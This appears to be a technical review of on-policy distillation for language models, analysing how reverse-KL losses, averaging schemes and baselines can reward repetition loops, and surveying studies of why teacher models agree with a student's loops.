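A token whose probability $p$ is close to 1 hardly moves, because the update to its score is proportional to $1-p$ and converting that update into a change in probability multiplies it by about $1-p$ again. In the loop, a sampled repeat raises its own probability by about 0.0000018$\eta$. A sampled exit lowers its own probability by about 0.045$\eta$, because its advantage is much larger in magnitude and its probability isn't close to 1.

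Exits from the loop are a hundred times rarer than this comparison suggests, but they still account for more than 99% of the expected movement toward repetition. In this example, the student learns to loop almost entirely because training penalizes tokens that leave the loop. The small positive advantages on the repeated tokens stand out in a plot but contribute very little.

The same formula suggests that a loop's first few repetitions matter most. Suppose that when a phrase starts for the second time, the student assigns its continuation a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.8. The expected change at that prefix is about 380 times as large as at the prefix where the student is already 99% certain. If the teacher detected a loop only after fifty repetitions, small corrections would by then have almost no effect on the student.

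Computing the loss over the full vocabulary instead of sampled tokens doesn't remove this problem. The full-vocabulary update is the average of the sampled-token updates, so it has less noise but the same direction and scaling by the student's probability. Zhang, Liao and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a top-K reverse-KL loss. On math problems, the share of rollouts that reached the 4,096-token limit rose from 14% to 100% over 200 steps, and the output became repetitive.

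These formulas treat each prefix separately, but a real model uses the same parameters at every prefix. When an update included only one position, the sampled token's probability almost always moved in the direction of its advantage. With whole batches, this happened only about half the time, because updates at other positions interfered. The formulas therefore describe what each prefix contributes to training, but the actual change at any one prefix can differ.

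### The feedback between visits and updates

An update also depends on how often the student visits each prefix. Luo and colleagues split the total into prefixes outside repetitive stretches and prefixes inside them:

$$g = \sum_{c \notin R} s(c)\,\Delta(c) \;+\; \sum_{c \in R} s(c)\,\Delta(c)$$

$R$ is the set of loop prefixes, $s(c)$ is how often prefix $c$ occurs in the student's rollouts, and $\Delta(c)$ is the average update at that prefix. As loops become more common, the second sum makes up more of the update. If that sum makes the student more likely to continue a loop, the next batch contains even more loop prefixes.

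Loops can make up a larger share of the student's tokens without the student entering them more often, because each loop can last longer. Suppose ordinary answers take 200 tokens and 5% of answers run into a loop. Loops make up about 2% of all tokens if they last 100 tokens on average, and 20% if they last 1,000.

The split doesn't prove that the feedback occurs, since one can divide any update this way. The feedback depends on the direction of $\Delta(c)$ inside the loop, so it requires the teacher to expect more repetition than the student does. In the example, the feedback also limits itself, because the push disappears once the student reaches 0.999.

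Loops contribute less to training than their share of tokens suggests, but they might still dominate it. If a 200-token answer is followed by 1,000 loop tokens, the loop supplies about a third of the total expected push on the token scores, because the push is about ten times weaker at a loop prefix than at an ordinary one. That is a large share for text in which the student's own probabilities barely change. The loop's pushes also come from nearly identical prefixes, so they probably add up, while pushes from ordinary text partly cancel. Through the shared parameters, a settled loop could then influence other prefixes more than it influences itself, although we can't tell from this arithmetic whether that influence leads to more loops.

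### Sums, averages and baselines

A training program combines thousands of token advantages into one update, and the way it combines them can create an incentive that isn't present in any single advantage. In the example, the first 200 tokens have a total expected advantage of about −21, an average of −0.105 per token. Adding the 1,000 loop tokens lowers the total to about −35 but raises the average to −0.029.

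*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper about answering questions in one language from evidence in another, points out that the summed KL equals the output length times the average KL. A penalty on the sum therefore penalizes long outputs more, and the paper recommends using the average to remove this bias. Inside a repetition loop, though, this bias is useful because it is the only reason the extra tokens increase the loss.

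Gu and colleagues encountered the bias in practice. When they credited each token with the sum of the advantages from that point on, they found that this favored short responses and led the student to produce empty ones. They therefore divided the later part of the sum by the number of tokens in it. This removes the benefit of stopping early, but it also gives a token early in the answer more credit if a long stretch of low-loss repetition follows.

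Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, describe this as an escape from punishment. If a wrong answer of $n$ tokens has a total advantage of $S$, and $m$ filler tokens with an average advantage of $f$ follow it, the average over the whole rollout is

$$\frac{S + m f}{n + m}$$

As $m$ grows, $S$ matters less and the average approaches $f$. In their runs, the average advantage kept rising while responses got longer and accuracy fell.

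The formula explains why the reported average can improve during a failure. It may not explain why the student fails, because the training loss gives each token its own advantage, so a filler token gets no direct credit for diluting an earlier penalty.

The averaging method can still create an incentive, because it determines how much each token's loss counts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning (RL) for language models, describes two common methods. A token mean averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, so longer rollouts count for more. A per-sequence mean averages within each rollout first, so every rollout counts equally. Suppose a batch has one 200-token rollout and one 1,200-token rollout whose last 1,000 tokens are a loop. The loop tokens then have 71% of the weight under the token mean and 42% under the per-sequence mean.

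The per-sequence mean gives loops less weight, but it also encourages them. An early token with an advantage of −0.5 has a weight of 1/200 in the short answer and 1/1,200 in the long one, so the update pushes its probability down six times as hard in the short answer. Since advantages are negative on average, choices that lead to long rollouts tend to lose less probability than choices that lead to short ones. Tokens with positive advantages get a larger boost in short answers. That could contribute to the opposite failure that Wang, Wang and colleagues describe, in which a student writes a safe opening phrase to which the teacher assigns high probability and then stops.

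Many RL programs also subtract a baseline, such as the average advantage in the batch. For a batch containing only the looping answer above, the baseline is −0.029. Subtracting it moves the average advantage to −0.075 for ordinary tokens and +0.015 for loop tokens. The advantage of a repeated token rises from +0.009 to +0.038. The loop now looks rewarded, but the exit's advantage also rises by 0.029. *KL for a KL* gives the general result that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled token, and a batch average depends on it only slightly. The subtraction can still matter in a small sample, because a stretch without exits then reinforces repetition about four times as strongly as it would without the baseline.

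The result doesn't hold under a per-sequence mean, because a token's weight then depends on the length of the sampled rollout. In that case, a baseline can remove some of the incentive to write more.

Baselines are easiest to interpret when every token in a rollout receives the rollout's overall score. Suppose a student answers the same prompt twice, once in 200 tokens and once with the loop added. If the score is the average over tokens, the answers get −0.105 and −0.029, and subtracting their mean gives −0.038 and +0.038. Training then raises the probability of every token in the looping answer. If the score is the sum, subtracting the mean gives about +7 and −7, and training lowers the probability of the looping answer. In both cases the raw scores already favored one answer, and the baseline only gave the two scores opposite signs.

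Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GR-OPD*, trained students on a whole-rollout score of this kind, an average in which each token counted 1% less than the one before it. The discount reduces the incentive to loop but doesn't remove it, since adding the loop in the example still improves the score from −0.105 to −0.093. In all five teacher-student pairs, accuracy on the training problems rose briefly and then fell while responses grew toward the length limit.

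Subtracting most of the average score for the same prompt made training stable. This is hard to explain by averaging alone, because the subtraction doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. One possible explanation is that scores were mostly negative, so without the subtraction, training lowered the probability of nearly everything the student wrote, including the tokens that end an answer.

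### Credit for later tokens

Sequence-level training follows the exact gradient of the reverse KL between whole texts, which Wang, Yang and colleagues write as two terms:

$$-\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t z_t A_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t z_t \sum_{k>t} A_k\Big]$$

where $z_t$ is the gradient of the student's log-probability for token $t$. The first term improves agreement at the prefixes the student already visits. The second accounts for how each token changes the prefixes that come after it. Token-level training drops the second term, which amounts to treating the visited prefixes as fixed.

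In a loop, this omission removes the penalty that later loop tokens would add to the token that starts the loop. Suppose the student enters the loop with a token to which it assigns probability 0.05 and the teacher assigns 0.01. Token-level training gives that token a credit of −1.6, whether the loop lasts ten tokens or ten thousand. Sequence-level training adds about −14 to that credit for 1,000 loop tokens.

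Even with this larger penalty, a thousand loop tokens are penalized only as much as about 134 tokens of ordinary text. If a hard problem needs another 500 tokens of ordinary reasoning, with a penalty of about 52, the summed score favors looping until the length limit, with a penalty of 14. Once the student matches the teacher's 0.999, further repetition adds no penalty. The only penalty left is for entering the loop, to which the teacher gave a low probability.

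Fu and colleagues explain why developers accept the bias of token-level training. Suppose no advantage exceeds $B_r$ in size and no gradient $z_t$ exceeds $B_s$. The token-level update adds up $T$ products, so its size is at most $TB_rB_s$. The sequence-level update multiplies a sum of $T$ advantages by a sum of $T$ gradients, so its size can reach $T^2B_rB_s$. Variance is at most the average squared size, which gives

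$$\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{token}}) \le T^2B_r^2B_s^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{sequence}}) \le T^4B_r^2B_s^2$$

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by 10,000. These are worst cases, and real variances may grow more slowly.

The team tested the trade-off with a network of about 4,000 parameters that moved a point along a line. In one task, the point had to move from +2 to −3. The other task was the mirror image. The team trained a teacher for each task and distilled both teachers into one student, varying how much credit each step received for later steps. With no such credit, the student consistently moved toward the target in both tasks. With full credit, it often drifted to the wrong place. In several runs with strong or full credit, the gradient's variance stayed at least ten times higher than with weaker credit.

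The teachers may have been part of the problem. In the similar experiment by Zhang, Chai and colleagues, full credit worked when the student started close to the teacher, but did worse when the student started further away and produced text on which the teacher's feedback was unreliable. In a loop, the penalty for entering has to come from thousands of later tokens, where the text is least familiar to the teacher.

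The versions of the loss therefore differ in how they treat a student that could stop after 200 tokens but goes on to repeat itself for 1,000:

| How the loss uses the advantages | Effect of adding the loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's own, all tokens weighted equally | No later credit reaches the entry token | Fails to punish entering the loop |
| Each token's own, averaged within each rollout | Earlier penalties count one-sixth as much | Favors looping |
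| Sum over the rollout | −21 becomes −35 | Punishes looping until the models agree |
| Average over the rollout | −0.105 becomes −0.029 | Favors looping |
| Average with a 1% discount per token | −0.105 becomes −0.093 | Slightly favors looping |

Once the student is in a repetition loop, even training on the loss in the first row lengthens the loop if the teacher gives the next repetition a higher probability than the student does.

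## Why language models expect repeated text to continue

Whether on-policy distillation (OPD) lengthens a student's repetition loops depends on the probability the teacher assigns to the next repetition. Researchers have studied this probability in single language models, without distillation, since 2019. It rises quickly as text repeats, even when the text is meaningless.

### The first measurements

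In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, 73.66% of the continuations fell into repetition, compared with 0.28% of the human originals. Yet the model gave the greedy text a much higher typical probability per token, about 0.67 compared with 0.08 for the human text. Perplexity, the inverse of that probability, was 1.50 for the greedy text and 12.38 for the human text.

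The team also fed the model phrases repeated many times. For the vast majority of phrases, the probability the model assigned to the phrase rose with each repetition, even if the phrase was a random string of words.

In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect on whole sentences. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then gave it 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens, each repeated 100 times. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens in each set were more probable than at their first appearance. The average probability rose with further repetitions, then leveled off. It rose fastest for sentences to which the model initially assigned high probability, which include most sentences a model writes itself.

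Only 0.02% of the sentences in the training articles repeated the one before, so the model probably learned a general habit of copying by training on other kinds of repetition.

### How induction heads copy

One mechanism for this copying is well understood. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, contains many attention heads. At each position in a text, a head gives weights to earlier positions and brings forward information from those with high weights. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Suppose a text contains "Ram went to the market" and the name "Ram" later comes up again:

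1. At the first "went", a head in an early layer has stored the information that the preceding token was "Ram".
2. At the second "Ram", an induction head in a later layer searches for positions whose stored preceding token matches the current one. It finds "went".
3. The head copies "went" toward the output, which raises its probability as the next token.
4. If the model writes "went", the same search now leads to "to", and so on through the sentence.

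The search works on any tokens, so it could explain why random strings also become more probable. In a loop, it finds many earlier copies, all followed by the same next token.

Evidence that induction heads cause loops is mixed. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) identified induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B by repeating random sequences and measuring how strongly each head attended to the matching place in earlier copies. The study then took 100 texts in which the model had looped and switched off heads at the point where the repetition began. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetition, but switching off more brought some of it back. Switching off random heads also reduced repetition somewhat.

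The same intervention badly damaged the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. On five tasks that required recognizing a pattern from ten examples, the share of pattern-fitting cases that the model correctly identified fell by 53 to 77 percentage points. Switching off certain neurons in the middle layers reduced repetition with little of this damage, so repetition and learning from examples are at least partly separable.

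An independent researcher reported the opposite effect on LessWrong. Removing induction heads from GPT-2 small and medium made the output more repetitive, while removing other heads had almost no effect. The results may not conflict, because this experiment counted repeated tokens within short windows of ordinary output, whereas Doan and colleagues intervened in loops that had already started. Removing induction heads could make a model less coherent in general and also make an existing loop easier to leave.

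Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found some evidence that loops start and continue through different mechanisms. They gave Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and decoded greedily. About 82% of the outputs looped. They then induced the same loops by putting two copies of the repeated sequence in the prompt. Two attention heads contributed in both conditions, but in the natural loops they reached full strength only after about two cycles, while many other heads favored the repetition from the start. Copying heads may therefore continue a loop that something else started.

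In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that induction heads come to dominate the output and are a key driver of loops, but one of them withdrew the paper in December 2025.

### When copying is the right prediction

Models learn to copy because copying usually predicts text well. A name that appears once in an article tends to appear again, and when its first half appears, the second half nearly always follows. The same is true of technical terms, quotations, variable names in code and the lines of a form.

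Xu and colleagues found that discouraging all copying makes a model's text less similar to human writing. They trained models on artificially repeated sentences with a penalty on the repeated tokens. One version of the penalty cut the probability of a repeated sentence to nearly zero after a single occurrence, and the resulting text scored 0.66 on a measure of similarity to human writing. Text from a version that lowered the probability gradually scored 0.77.

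Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace loops to the training data. They found a strong correlation between repetition in the data and repetition in the output, and greatly reduced loops by dropping attention to repeated words during training. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts this account with the one based on copying circuits, but also cites evidence that how often pairs of tokens recur in the training text determines whether induction heads form at all. Repetitive data could therefore be why the copying circuits exist.

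High confidence inside a loop can even be the correct forecast. Suppose an ordinary writer repeats the previous sentence 0.02% of the time, while one document in 100,000 comes from a source that repeats itself 99% of the time, such as a broken web page or a machine log. After $n$ verbatim repetitions, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the text comes from the repetitive source as

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\left(\frac{0.99}{0.0002}\right)^n$$

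After a sentence has repeated once, the probability that the document is a loop is about 5%. After two repetitions, it is above 99%, and the best estimate of the chance that the sentence will appear again is close to 99%. Even a forecaster who had hardly ever seen a looping document should then expect the loop to continue, whether or not the document is worth reading.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of learning in a small transformer trained on walks through a graph, in which each step had a 30% chance of returning to the start. The model kept roughly that probability however often a walk had already returned. They then replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that went back and forth endlessly, and the model's probability of returning rose toward 1 as a loop persisted. An ordinary walk steps forward from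 the start and straight back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while an endless walk does this every time. After six such round trips in a row, the odds that the walk is endless are 0.001/0.21⁶ ≈ 12, or a probability of 92%, so the model's high probability of returning was justified. In one setting with low randomness, the average number of returns rose from 6 to 34 and accuracy fell by half.

When a student in on-policy distillation gets stuck repeating itself, the teacher's prediction that the repetition will continue may still be accurate, since the student probably will repeat itself again. But a useful training signal would favor a token that ends the loop.

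### Why reasoning models loop

Loops became less common as models grew and as developers trained them on better examples of following instructions. They reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%.

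A student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. In one mechanism, the student can't tell the correct next step from several others that look equally plausible. If the teacher takes the correct step with probability $1-p$ and restates something with probability $p$, a student facing $n$ indistinguishable steps learns to give

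$$\frac{1-p}{n}\ \text{to each step, and } p \text{ to restating}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the student assigns a probability of 0.14 to each step and 0.3 to restating. Its most probable choice is therefore to restate, whereas the teacher's is to make progress. After restating, the student will probably face the same choice again. In the graph task with these numbers, the greedy model reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random.

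A second mechanism can cause repetition even when the model's errors are small. When several paths were equally good, the model slightly preferred one or two, and it tended to keep that preference each time it returned to the same choice. With greedy decoding, it therefore retried the same failed path, and accuracy was 44%, compared with about 99% when decoding included some randomness.

In both cases the student's problem begins before the text repeats, when the teacher may still assign a higher probability to a better step. OPD could help at that point by making the student more likely to take that step. Once the repetition starts, the copying effect works against OPD. Experiments measure the strength of this effect by giving teachers loops written by students.

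In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied how models start to loop. Before a model repeated itself word for word, it often restated the same ideas in different words and frequently tried to reconsider. When the verbatim loop began, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities dropped sharply toward zero.

### Size, reinforcement learning and temperature

Duan and colleagues also built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The two teams used different problems, decoding settings and definitions of a loop, so results are comparable only within a column of the table.

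| Model | AIME, greedy (Pipis and colleagues) | LoopBench (Duan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 62% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 30% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

Pipis and colleagues conclude that larger models loop less, but Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and looping across all their models. Some of the disagreement may come from counting two kinds of loop together. In the Qwen3 family, loops of repeated statements fell from 10% of LoopBench responses at 8 billion parameters to 4% at 32 billion, but loops of repeated digits rose from 19% to 26%, so the total barely changed.

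Larger models may also be less likely to leave a loop once they are in one. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that larger versions of GPT-2 and Pythia needed more randomness to escape the same kind of loop. In Mahaut and Franzon's experiments, the probability of repetition rose more sharply in the larger Pythia models. If this holds for current models, a large teacher could rarely loop in its own writing yet be more confident than a small student that the student's loop will continue. The evidence comes from models with at most a few billion parameters, so it is a reason to test teachers directly rather than rely on how often they loop in their own writing.

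There is little evidence on the effect of reinforcement learning (RL). Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a small amount of additional RL, and the two differed by at most about two percentage points in both tests. Teachers trained with much more RL could behave differently.

Raising the sampling temperature clearly reduces looping. The temperature $T$ divides the scores of all tokens before the model converts them into probabilities. Greedy decoding corresponds to $T = 0$, and $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the repeated token's score exceeds that of the best alternative by $\Delta$, then

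$$\frac{P(\text{exit})}{P(\text{repeat})} = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

when those are the only two options. A model that gives the next repetition a probability of 0.99 at $T = 1$ stays in the loop for about 100 tokens on average. At $T = 0.6$, it stays for about 2,100. Farid found that $\Delta$ grows as a loop goes on and then levels off, so escape gets harder but doesn't become impossible.

Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). But Duan and colleagues still observed digit loops at a temperature of 1. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 models whose parameters had been compressed to two bits each. Going from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 reduced looping from 28.8% to 18.0% in the 32-billion-parameter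 model, but only from 94.6% to 90.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Sampling temperature affects how often a model escapes a loop, but not the underlying scores that determine the teacher's probabilities in OPD. A teacher that avoids loops because its developers run it at a suitable temperature may therefore still provide a signal that favors repetition.

The early finding about self-reinforcement carries over to recent open models. Pipis and colleagues saw the highest next-token probability climb toward 1 in two loops written by OpenThinker3-1.5B, and Duan and colleagues saw the same kind of jump in a 14-billion-parameter model. The early loop rates don't hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, which looped on about 5% of LoopBench problems with reasoning switched on and on none of the AIME problems. Those results show how often closed models loop, but not the probability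 they would assign to the next repetition in a loop they did not write.

### Probable text and good text

Loops are one example of poor text to which language models assign high probability. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) examined a model that translated English into German. Translation programs normally use beam search, which keeps a limited number of promising partial translations and can miss the most probable full translation. Stahlberg and Byrne devised an exact search that always finds it. For more than half of the test sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

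This happens because the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a good 20-token translation has an average probability of 0.8 per token, its total probability is about 0.012. An empty translation with a probability of 0.02 would score higher, even though random sampling would produce it only one time in 50. Keeping more candidates during the search therefore makes the output worse past a certain point. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes an experiment in which translation quality peaked when the search kept ten candidates, then declined as the translations became too short. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large also tended to stop immediately when the search kept 64 or more.

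The total probability thus favors stopping early, while the average per token favors loops. Holtzman and colleagues note that human writing rarely stays highly predictable for long, and suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, a better predictor of human text would still assign some worthless text a higher probability than good text.

OPD trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities rather than simply to search for the teacher's most probable text. A student that matched the translation model exactly would leave 2% of such sentences blank. The gap between probability and quality matters more when the student has already written something bad, because a high probability may then mean only that more bad text is likely to follow.

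## Tests in which the teacher is given a student's repetition loop

In 2026, several teams gave a teacher a student's repetition loop and recorded its next-token probabilities, or let it write the next few hundred tokens. Inside loops, the teacher's next-token predictions nearly always matched the student's, and when the teacher continued the text, it usually kept repeating. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this degenerate agreement, because the two models give nearly the same next-token probabilities on text that is worthless as a whole.

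### Agreement inside the loop

Yu and colleagues trained students on math problems with on-policy distillation (OPD) and examined the rollouts that had turned into loops. In one, the student wrote "You are a helpful assistant." over and over. As the number of copies grew, the student and teacher came to concentrate their next-token probabilities on the same continuation. Their most probable token was the same at every position, and the median KL divergence between them fell to 0.0004 nats.

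The near-zero KL shows that the training signal in this loop was very weak, but not whether it favored longer loops. If a student gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.998 and the teacher gives it 0.999, the reverse KL is about 0.0004, and training would lengthen the average loop from 500 tokens toward 1,000. If the probabilities are swapped, the KL is about 0.0003, and training would shorten the average loop from 1,000 tokens toward 500.

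One loop is little evidence, and this one repeats a stock instruction that chat models have probably seen many times, so Yu and colleagues also ran a controlled test. For each looping rollout, they built prefixes with different numbers of copies of the repeating unit and measured both models on the same tokens after each prefix. More copies lowered both the KL and the teacher's entropy, and sixteen copies cut the KL by a factor of 63.

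The scored tokens were identical, so the drop can't come from some tokens being easier to predict than others. Some of it could come from length, since sixteen copies make a longer prefix than one, and a non-repetitive prefix of the same length would have ruled this out. But single language models also grow more confident with each copy, so repetition is the likelier cause. Two models can have a low KL because they are unsure in the same way, but here the teacher's entropy fell, which means it was becoming more certain.

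*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the same pattern outside mathematics, in models that write formal specifications of what a program should do. In 26 looping outputs, the teacher ranked the student's next token first 98.9% of the time within the loop, compared with 90.7% before it. The loss per token, a non-negative estimate of KL, fell from 0.136 to 0.019. However, looping or cut-off answers accounted for only one of the 60 benchmark problems that the student lost under OPD.

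### Letting the teacher write on

Even a teacher that agrees with the student on almost every token might soon leave the loop if it were doing the writing. To check, Yu and colleagues picked student responses in which at least 30% of the tokens belonged to a repetitive stretch. They cut each response 200 tokens after the repetition began, gave the prompt and the remaining text to Qwen3-8B, and had it write 256 more tokens with greedy decoding. They then computed

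$$C = \frac{|G \cap P|}{|G|}$$

where $G$ is the set of different eight-token sequences in the teacher's continuation and $P$ is the set of those in the last 256 tokens of the student's text. They counted the loop as preserved if $C$ was at least 0.8. This happened in 93% of cases, and most of those had a $C$ of 1 or close to it.

The criterion is strict. A continuation that repeated for 200 tokens and then moved on would have counted as an escape, because a ten-token loop contains only ten different eight-token sequences, however long it runs. If the teacher leaves the loop and writes three new tokens, it adds about three new sequences, and $C$ falls to 10/13, or 0.77. In the preserved cases, the teacher must therefore have stayed in the loop for nearly all of the 256 tokens.

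Greedy decoding is a bigger problem, because it would keep a teacher in the loop even if the teacher gave each repeated token a probability of only 0.6. If the teacher sampled at a temperature of 1 instead, it would leave the loop within 256 tokens about 92% of the time at a probability of 0.99, and about 23% of the time at 0.999. All of these teachers would score 100% in the greedy test, but they would give a student very different training signals. The tiny KL in the first example suggests that Qwen3-8B was close to certain in that case. Repeating the test with sampling would show how often it is that certain.

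The 93% applies to persistent loops, because a loop that a model can easily leave is usually too short to fill 30% of a response. Selecting persistent loops is reasonable because they take up most of the space in a training batch, but the rate could be lower for loops that end sooner. The cut at 200 tokens also gives the teacher very different amounts of repetition, depending on the length of the repeated text. A six-token phrase would have appeared more than 30 times by then, and an 80-token paragraph only two or three times.

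### Continuing a loop and starting one

A teacher may continue a student's loop even though it might not have started one itself. To test this, Zhang, Liao and colleagues had the teacher, Qwen3-8B, write from the original prompt and from student prefixes cut at various points around the first repeated paragraph. They counted an output as looping if at least five consecutive tokens repeated at least twice. The teacher rarely looped from the prompt alone, but it looped more often when the prefix ended near or after the start of the repetition.

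That definition of a loop is lenient, since a sound math solution can easily repeat a five-token phrase. The rates are therefore not comparable with the 93%, but they can be compared across starting points because the criterion was the same for all of them.

The result suggests that the useful part of the teacher's signal comes before the loop. If the teacher rarely loops by itself, it should give a low probability to at least some of the steps that lead to a loop. However, the teacher's tendency to loop was already higher near the start of the repetition, so the student may have been heading for a loop before it repeated anything word for word. This fits the rewording that Duan and colleagues observed before verbatim loops.

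The loops in this test had an unusual cause. The student and teacher used different termination tokens, and training had made the student less likely to use its own. The student therefore tended to write past the point where the teacher would have stopped, so it is unsurprising that the teacher seldom looped when it started from the prompt. Other loops may start in ways that the teacher is more likely to produce.

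A case study by Fu and colleagues may be one such test. It examines one long rollout by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher. After the student had effectively reached an answer, the teacher still gave high probability to words that prolong the reasoning, such as "implies", and after "confirm" it gave more probability to further checking than to stopping. Later the student repeated "wait" many times, and the teacher's probabilities did little to discourage the repetition.

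Fu and colleagues suspect that some of this reflects the teacher's own writing habits. That is plausible, because a smaller model from the same series often looped in the greedy test by Pipis and colleagues. If a teacher would have written "wait" twenty times by itself, its high probabilities accurately reflect a flaw in the teacher and aren't evidence that unfamiliar text misled it. Keeping the student close to the teacher's usual text wouldn't help in that case.

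### Long stretches of low KL

In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from KL values rather than from loops, recording the reverse KL at every token of 100 rollouts from early in training and 100 from near the end. The teacher was again Qwen3-8B. More than 60% of the rollouts contained at least one extended stretch of low KL, and the KL often stayed lower afterward than it had been before. Xin and colleagues interpret these stretches as a trap in which the student has made a reasoning error or begun to repeat itself and the teacher's predictions follow the faulty text, so they end the rollout there.

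The 60% figure partly follows from how they defined "low". They averaged the KL over a sliding window of 64 tokens and took the lowest average from each recent rollout. Their standard setting puts the threshold above 70% of these minima, so about 70% of rollouts must contain a low window. They also require four low windows in a row, but this excludes few rollouts because neighboring windows share 63 of their 64 tokens. A student that solved every problem correctly could produce a similar figure.

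The timing of the low-KL stretches is better evidence. They began earlier in rollouts from the start of training than in those from the end. Before training, the smaller of the two students solved only about 9% of the test problems, so correct solutions are unlikely to explain most of its early agreement with the teacher.

Xin and colleagues also tried to measure how much these tokens contribute to learning. They divided each rollout into the parts before, during and after the first low-KL stretch, and computed the gradient from each part separately. For each layer of the network, they subtracted the parameters at the start of training from those at the end, and found the $k$ directions in which the layer had changed most. The share of a gradient $g$ that lies along those directions is

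$$\rho = \frac{\|U_k U_k^\top g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are the directions. This share was largest for tokens before the low-KL stretch. It was substantially smaller during the stretch and didn't fully recover afterward, even where the KL rose again.

This is only indirect evidence about which tokens are useful. The directions in $U_k$ show how training changed the student, which may not be how it needed to change. They also depend partly on the tokens under test. Tokens with a high KL tend to have large gradients, so they contribute more to the total change and would align with it even if they taught the student nothing useful. Squaring also removes the sign, so a gradient that would exactly undo the learned change scores as high as one that would reinforce it.

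Xin and colleagues also compared the teacher's five most probable tokens at each position, and the results agree with the gradient analysis. Before the low-KL stretches, these tokens were often mathematical terms and words that connect steps of an argument. Within the stretches, they were more often fragments of the problem or of nearby text. This is consistent with the teacher switching from reasoning to copying, although the paper shows the tokens as word clouds, without counts. Neither analysis separates repetition loops from other kinds of agreement, so both provide weaker evidence about loops than the tests that start from one.

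### Worthless text that doesn't repeat

The evidence on other kinds of worthless text is much thinner. Yu and colleagues print four failed answers from a student trained with OPD, all to problems that it got wrong in eight attempts out of eight:

- In the first, a fluent paragraph about the domain of a logarithm repeats 399 times.
- In the second, the student finds the right answer, then invents 149 further "subproblems" in the style of the prompt and answers each one.
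- The third repeats a meaningless line with a timestamp 1,322 times.
- The last begins as a jumble of unrelated words, code and characters from several scripts, then turns into a single repeated character.

Yu and colleagues argue that in each case the teacher also gave the repetition high probability once it was established, but they report no teacher probabilities for these examples. Their other tests make this a fair inference for the repetitive parts, but not for the jumble, where the teacher has no earlier copy to follow.

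The teacher might penalize nonsense text heavily or hardly at all. If the student gives a nonsense token a probability of 0.01 and the teacher gives it 0.00001, the advantage is −6.9, a heavy penalty. But if both models spread their probability thinly over the vocabulary, each might give the token about 0.00001. The advantage is then close to zero, as it is in a loop, even though neither model is confident. Scoring a few hundred such passages would show which response is more common.

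The only example with teacher scores comes from the case study by Fu and colleagues, in which the student drifts into malformed Chinese. The teacher still gave high probability to several tokens. But the passage is closer to muddled reasoning than to random text. It lists possible answer sheets as rows of zeros and ones, rejects them and starts over, so many of its words are easy to predict from the text around them.

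The tests on loops also cover few models. The continuation tests by Yu and colleagues and by Zhang, Liao and colleagues, and the KL analysis by Xin and colleagues, all used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on mathematics. All three teams also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base as a student. Their results support each other, but they are evidence about roughly one pair of models. Models from the same family probably learned from similar text, which may make them agree more closely in a loop than unrelated models would. The tests also didn't compare teachers of different sizes, so it is unknown whether a much larger teacher would be more confident that a loop will continue, as the experiments on small models suggest, or better at ending it.

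### What remains of the "unhackable" claim

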